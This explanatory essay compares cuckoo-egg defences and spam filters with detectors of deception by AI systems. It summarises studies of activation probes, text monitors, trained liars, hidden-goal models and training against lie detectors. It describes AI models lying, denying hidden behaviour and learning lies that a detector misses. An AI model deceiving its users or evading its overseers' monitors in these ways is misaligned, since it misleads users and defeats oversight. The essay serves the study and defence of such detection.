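Natural selection shaped the drongo's defence against cuckoo eggs, but people have to design detectors of deception by AI systems. They can learn from the email spam filter, which has faced adaptable opponents since the late 1990s. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* observes that efforts to combat spam have shaped spam itself. *Review of new book The Folly of Fools* (2011) compares the arms race described in Trivers's book on deceit to the contest that produced both better spam filters and cleverer spammers. Spam filters also have to stop honest advertisements that nobody asked for, but they face many of the same problems as detectors of AI deception.

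### Reading words and reading activity

The simplest detector of AI deception is a second language model that reads what the first one wrote. Such a text monitor can detect contradictions, for example when an agent reports success after its records show a failure. Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A text monitor is of little use when neither the answer nor the chain of thought contains any sign of the lie.

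The other main kind of detector reads the model's internal activity, which no victim in nature can do. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers, called activations, represents the current state of the computation. A probe is a small program that learns to tell deceptive from honest answers by these numbers. The simplest probe calculates a score

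w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b,

where the a's are activations. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until known deceptive answers score high and known honest ones score low.

Researchers can also ask the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you lie?", without taking the reply at face value. They might examine the model's activations as it replies, or compare the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

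Cooney, Africa and Irving tested four detectors for the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026). They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted. Guessing scores 50%, and the average person judging a stranger scores 54%. In one test, a written instruction gave each model a reason to lie about trivia questions it could answer correctly. The other test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to behave in some hidden way, such as inventing academic citations, and to deny it when asked.

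| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Probe that reads activations during the reply to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier that uses yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, scored 82% on the trained liars. Part of this success comes from the test's design, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The "Did you lie?" probe did well when a model got its secret from a written instruction, so training a model to lie seems to have made its lies harder for this probe to detect.

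Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report better results with probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contain a false statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They tested the probes on agents that all had an ordinary task, while some agents also had a secret second task. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive item a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. In one set of tasks, the best probe scored 98.7%, and the best of the text monitors, which saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, scored 97.7%.

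The probes also did well on most models with hidden goals. They scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of eight such models, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on the last. But a much simpler detector, which measured only how likely the model was to admit or deny a lie in reply to a follow-up question, did about as well. Its median score was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. Choosing a good question may therefore matter as much here as having a sophisticated way to read activations.

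### Rare deception and false alarms

A highly accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are deceptive. A detector that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag, on average, 9.5 deceptive answers and about 100 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags will be correct.

The next table applies the same detector to other base rates.

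| Deceptive messages in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 8,000 | 7,600 | 20 | 99.7% |

The number of flags is weak evidence of how much deception there is. If none of the 10,000 answers were deceptive, the detector would still raise about 100 flags, and it could easily raise 109 by chance.

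Designers can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but they may lose most of the correct flags as well. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements with an AUROC of 97.9%. The probe caught 56.8% of the agents' deceptive runs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. AUROC doesn't reflect this loss because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag far too much. It can also understate a detector's advantage. On one large model, the best probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested beat a text monitor only slightly on AUROC, but caught at least 25 percentage points more of the deceptive steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

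Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, which lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

A detector can be worth having even if most of its flags are false alarms. By the cost-benefit condition for detection, if upkeep is negligible, acting on the flags in the first example is worthwhile when a missed deception does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. If each flag only leads a person to spend ten minutes checking an answer, finding nine or ten serious lies may justify 109 checks. But the same detector could do more harm than good if each flag shuts down a service that thousands of people rely on.

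Email poses nearly the opposite problem. Heckerman, an early developer of spam filters at Microsoft Research, reported with colleagues that spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80%. When that much email is spam, most of what almost any filter blocks will be spam, but false alarms can still make the filter unusable. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) discussed a filter older than his own that caught 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of wanted mail. If 8,000 of 10,000 emails were spam, it would correctly block 7,360 and wrongly block about 23. Graham judged such a filter unacceptable for many people, because losing a wanted email is so much worse than deleting an unwanted one.

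His own filter did far better, letting through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in one month. By then it had wrongly blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, though he warned that so few errors give only a rough estimate of the rate.

### Why detectors are hard to test

All these accuracy figures depend on knowing which answers were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough examples of AI systems that are certainly deceptive or certainly honest. By deception they mean strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. This is much narrower than the biological sense, which requires no intention. They focus on it because developers can often measure and correct simpler kinds, such as flattery, by observing behaviour, whereas a strategic deceiver might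 behave well whenever it is observed.

One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A stick insect deceives through its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be reasoning about what its owner believes, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit. Researchers can test a language model similarly by changing what its listener seems to know, but a single lie in a transcript doesn't show whether the model is using a strategy. A detector that recognises reflexes might miss strategies, or the reverse.

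Role-play is another source of doubt. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist might. It may have been writing fiction that it expected its reader to recognise as such.

Instructions can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even when questioned. They think it had probably come to believe this, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. In their sense, a system believes a statement to the extent that treating the system as if it believed the statement helps to predict what it does.

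Beliefs in this sense are easier to infer in animals than in language models. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so its actions reveal something about what it believes. Nobody knows what goals, if any, to attribute to a language model. In ordinary conversation, a model also produces only text, so observers cannot compare what it says with what it does.

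Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems and regard them as useful but insufficient. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its reasons for making them. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this, and mostly avoided having to establish what the model believed by training their probes on statements that contradict the preceding conversation. Belief became an issue again when they tested the probes on hidden goals. They trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with non-paying customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of those to non-paying customers, with a false alarm rate of 2% in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model did not "believe" it had the goal when talking to non-paying customers.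 That may be right, but without independent evidence of what a model believes, the same explanation could be given for any failure of a lie detector.

Actions can provide some of this evidence. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave the models tasks such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb can reveal the speaker's gender. In 78% of such tasks, models based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had learned, so the hidden belief affected more than their answers to direct questions. But this method only works for lies that affect a model's other behaviour, and the most dangerous lies may not do so.

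Natural selection tests detectors of deception through the victims' losses. A drongo that accepts a cuckoo egg usually loses its brood, so its way of judging eggs becomes a little rarer, and no one has to decide what the cuckoo intended. Spam filters get similar feedback because most recipients recognise spam and can report it. But a person who receives a false answer from an AI system may never find out, and developers cannot wait for disasters to learn which detectors work.

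A shortage of examples is a bigger problem for testing a detector than for building one. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the average AUROC by about five percentage points compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This is encouraging because honest answers are usually plentiful. But testing the probes still required balanced sets of labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues say that labelled examples of strategic deception are missing.

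### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers may want to use a detector to train a model to be honest, but this training could instead produce a model that lies in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, investigated when each outcome occurs.

Researchers built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and imagined two kinds of reviewer. Careful reviewers recognise lies but are expensive. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth unless something alerts them to the lie. A probe trained on 5% of the examples flagged suspicious answers, which then went to a careful reviewer. A lie that the probe missed scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that it caught −1.

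If the detector catches a share h of lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h.

This is less than the 1 point for honesty whenever h is above a third. Yet in the experiments, a detector that caught half of all lies was not good enough, because a model that can learn which lies succeed can tell those instead of average ones.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and shifts towards those that score best, so it can discover successful lies. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of trying out its own. The table gives the results for three of the trained models.

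| Training method | Lies the detector caught when labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies, to over 85% of the trained model's answers. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

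How far training let the model change also mattered. GRPO maximises

R − βD,

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Cundy and Gleave used a fairly honest reference model. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one left a model that mostly told undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

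They recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of lies, keeping the trained model close to an honest reference model, preferring training methods that explore little, and checking the result with a separate detector. The thresholds may not carry over to other systems, because the main experiments used one dataset and an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, with a formula in place of the reviewers. A larger model might need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. In a further experiment, predicting the rewards more accurately generally led to more deception at the same detection rate.

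The model adapted while the detector stayed fixed, so this was only half of an arms race. It still suggests why a detection rate measured on existing deceivers can mislead. A host that rejects 90% of today's cuckoo eggs might reject fewer of the eggs that cuckoos evolve in response.

### Lessons from evolved detectors

The best-supported lesson is that a detector's threshold should depend on the base rate of deception and the harm done by each kind of error. This follows from the arithmetic, and grey bushchats seem to apply it when they become more suspicious after meeting an obvious foreign egg. Graham also biased his spam filter, counting words from wanted mail twice so that it would block less of that mail, but he did not report testing this rule against alternatives. He left the base rate out of his formula because the share of spam in his mail varied from hour to hour. Designers of detectors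 of AI deception often don't know the base rate and would need large random audits to estimate it. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, even an infallible auditor who inspects 1,000 random answers has a 37% chance of finding no deception.

Using many cues also seems to help, although the tests are less clear. Drongos appear to judge eggs by several features of their pattern at once. Graham's filter learned that "free" in a subject line was much stronger evidence of spam than the same word in the body of an email. He thought the earlier filter had done badly mainly because it ignored the headers, but it had also been trained on only 626 emails. In a better comparison, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes that combined activations from several layers and many words scored 98% on one large model, against 89% for simple probes that used only the end of the exchange. On the other larger models,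 the four designs scored within five points of one another. More cues add little if they repeat the same information, as with egg signatures.

Drongos' egg signatures suggest another defence, varying the check between users. Graham argued that if every spam filter learns from its owner's mail, a spammer can't perfect a message against one copy of the filter and expect it to pass all the others. He was making a prediction about spammers, not reporting a result, and the benefit to drongos is an estimate from simulated pairings of real eggs. Applying the idea to AI systems is only an inference. Developers could give different users different probes or follow-up questions, so that a lie that passes one check fails many others. But each check would have to work well alone, and the benefit would shrink if the model could identify which one it faced.

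Magpie-larks that hear a duet can also look for the second bird, and designers can likewise check a second channel. Suppose everything the first detector flags goes to a second one that also catches 95% of deceptions and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. If their errors are independent, the second detector flags about 9 of the original 10 deceptions and one honest answer, so 90% of the final flags are right instead of 9%. Two detectors that read similar signs will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. That is a reason to combine a probe with a text monitor, or with a check of what an agent actually did. But the experiments by Cooney and by Hollinsworth compared detectors and did not measure the benefit of combining such different channels, so this lesson too is inferred.

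Spam filters provide direct evidence that detectors need continual updating. Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), ran six releases of the free filter SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. This is much like testing old and recent hosts against old and recent parasites. They counted how many of each release's new rules the messages matched. For every release except the newest, the count fell after the release date. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of spam from 2007.

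Spammers had apparently changed their methods in response. But the programmers had written the rules to fit recent spam, so ordinary changes in fashion could explain part of the decline. Guerra and colleagues also counted matched rules rather than blocked messages. Their results suggest keeping some old rules when adding new ones. In 2010 the newest release was best for only about 60% of spam, and messages suited to the 2007 release were becoming more common again. Their return resembles the cycles that may bring old egg colours back into favour among prinias.

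Better filters can also change what the remaining deceivers try to do. Brunton, in *Spam*, describes how filtering drove many ordinary sellers out of spamming and left it to criminals, who used messages to steal identities and card details or to spread viruses. Each message that gets through may therefore do more harm than before, even if fewer get through. If so, designers should accept more false alarms, which means reviewing how much harm each kind of error does as well as the rules for detecting deception.

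### Where the comparison fails

Designers can prepare for a deception before it appears. In evolution, a new deception usually has to spread before it selects for a defence, which is part of Trivers's case that deception evolves ahead of detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues could write thousands of artificial lies and train a detector on them before a real lie had harmed anyone. This advantage depends on the artificial lies being similar enough to those that matter, and Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test whether they are.

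Designers can also withhold a detector from training. A host that rejects cuckoo eggs inevitably favours cuckoos whose eggs it accepts. A developer, however, can train a model with one detector and use another only to check the result, so that training puts no direct pressure on the model to pass the second. Developers can easily undo this separation by discarding every model that fails the second detector and trying again until one passes. This selects for models that pass it, which may be honest or may only appear so.

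A third difference is that a developer can choose what to reward, whereas a drongo can't make an accepted egg less valuable to a cuckoo. In the scheme that Cundy and Gleave studied, lying would never have increased the reward if undetected lies had earned less than 1 point. They actually earned 2 points because cheap reviewers preferred them, and reviewers can't mark down lies they don't recognise. Changing that reward would require reviewers who recognise more lies, so better incentives may still depend on better detection.

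Natural selection also acts on the individual that suffers the loss. When an AI system deceives a user, however, the user bears the loss, while a company chooses the detector and sets its threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that expense is one reason developers had not applied powerful text monitors to some agents that misbehaved in 2026. Probes take far less computing power, which lowers the upkeep, k, in the detection formula. But a company that loses little from a missed deception may still choose a smaller k, or a more tolerant threshold, than its users would.
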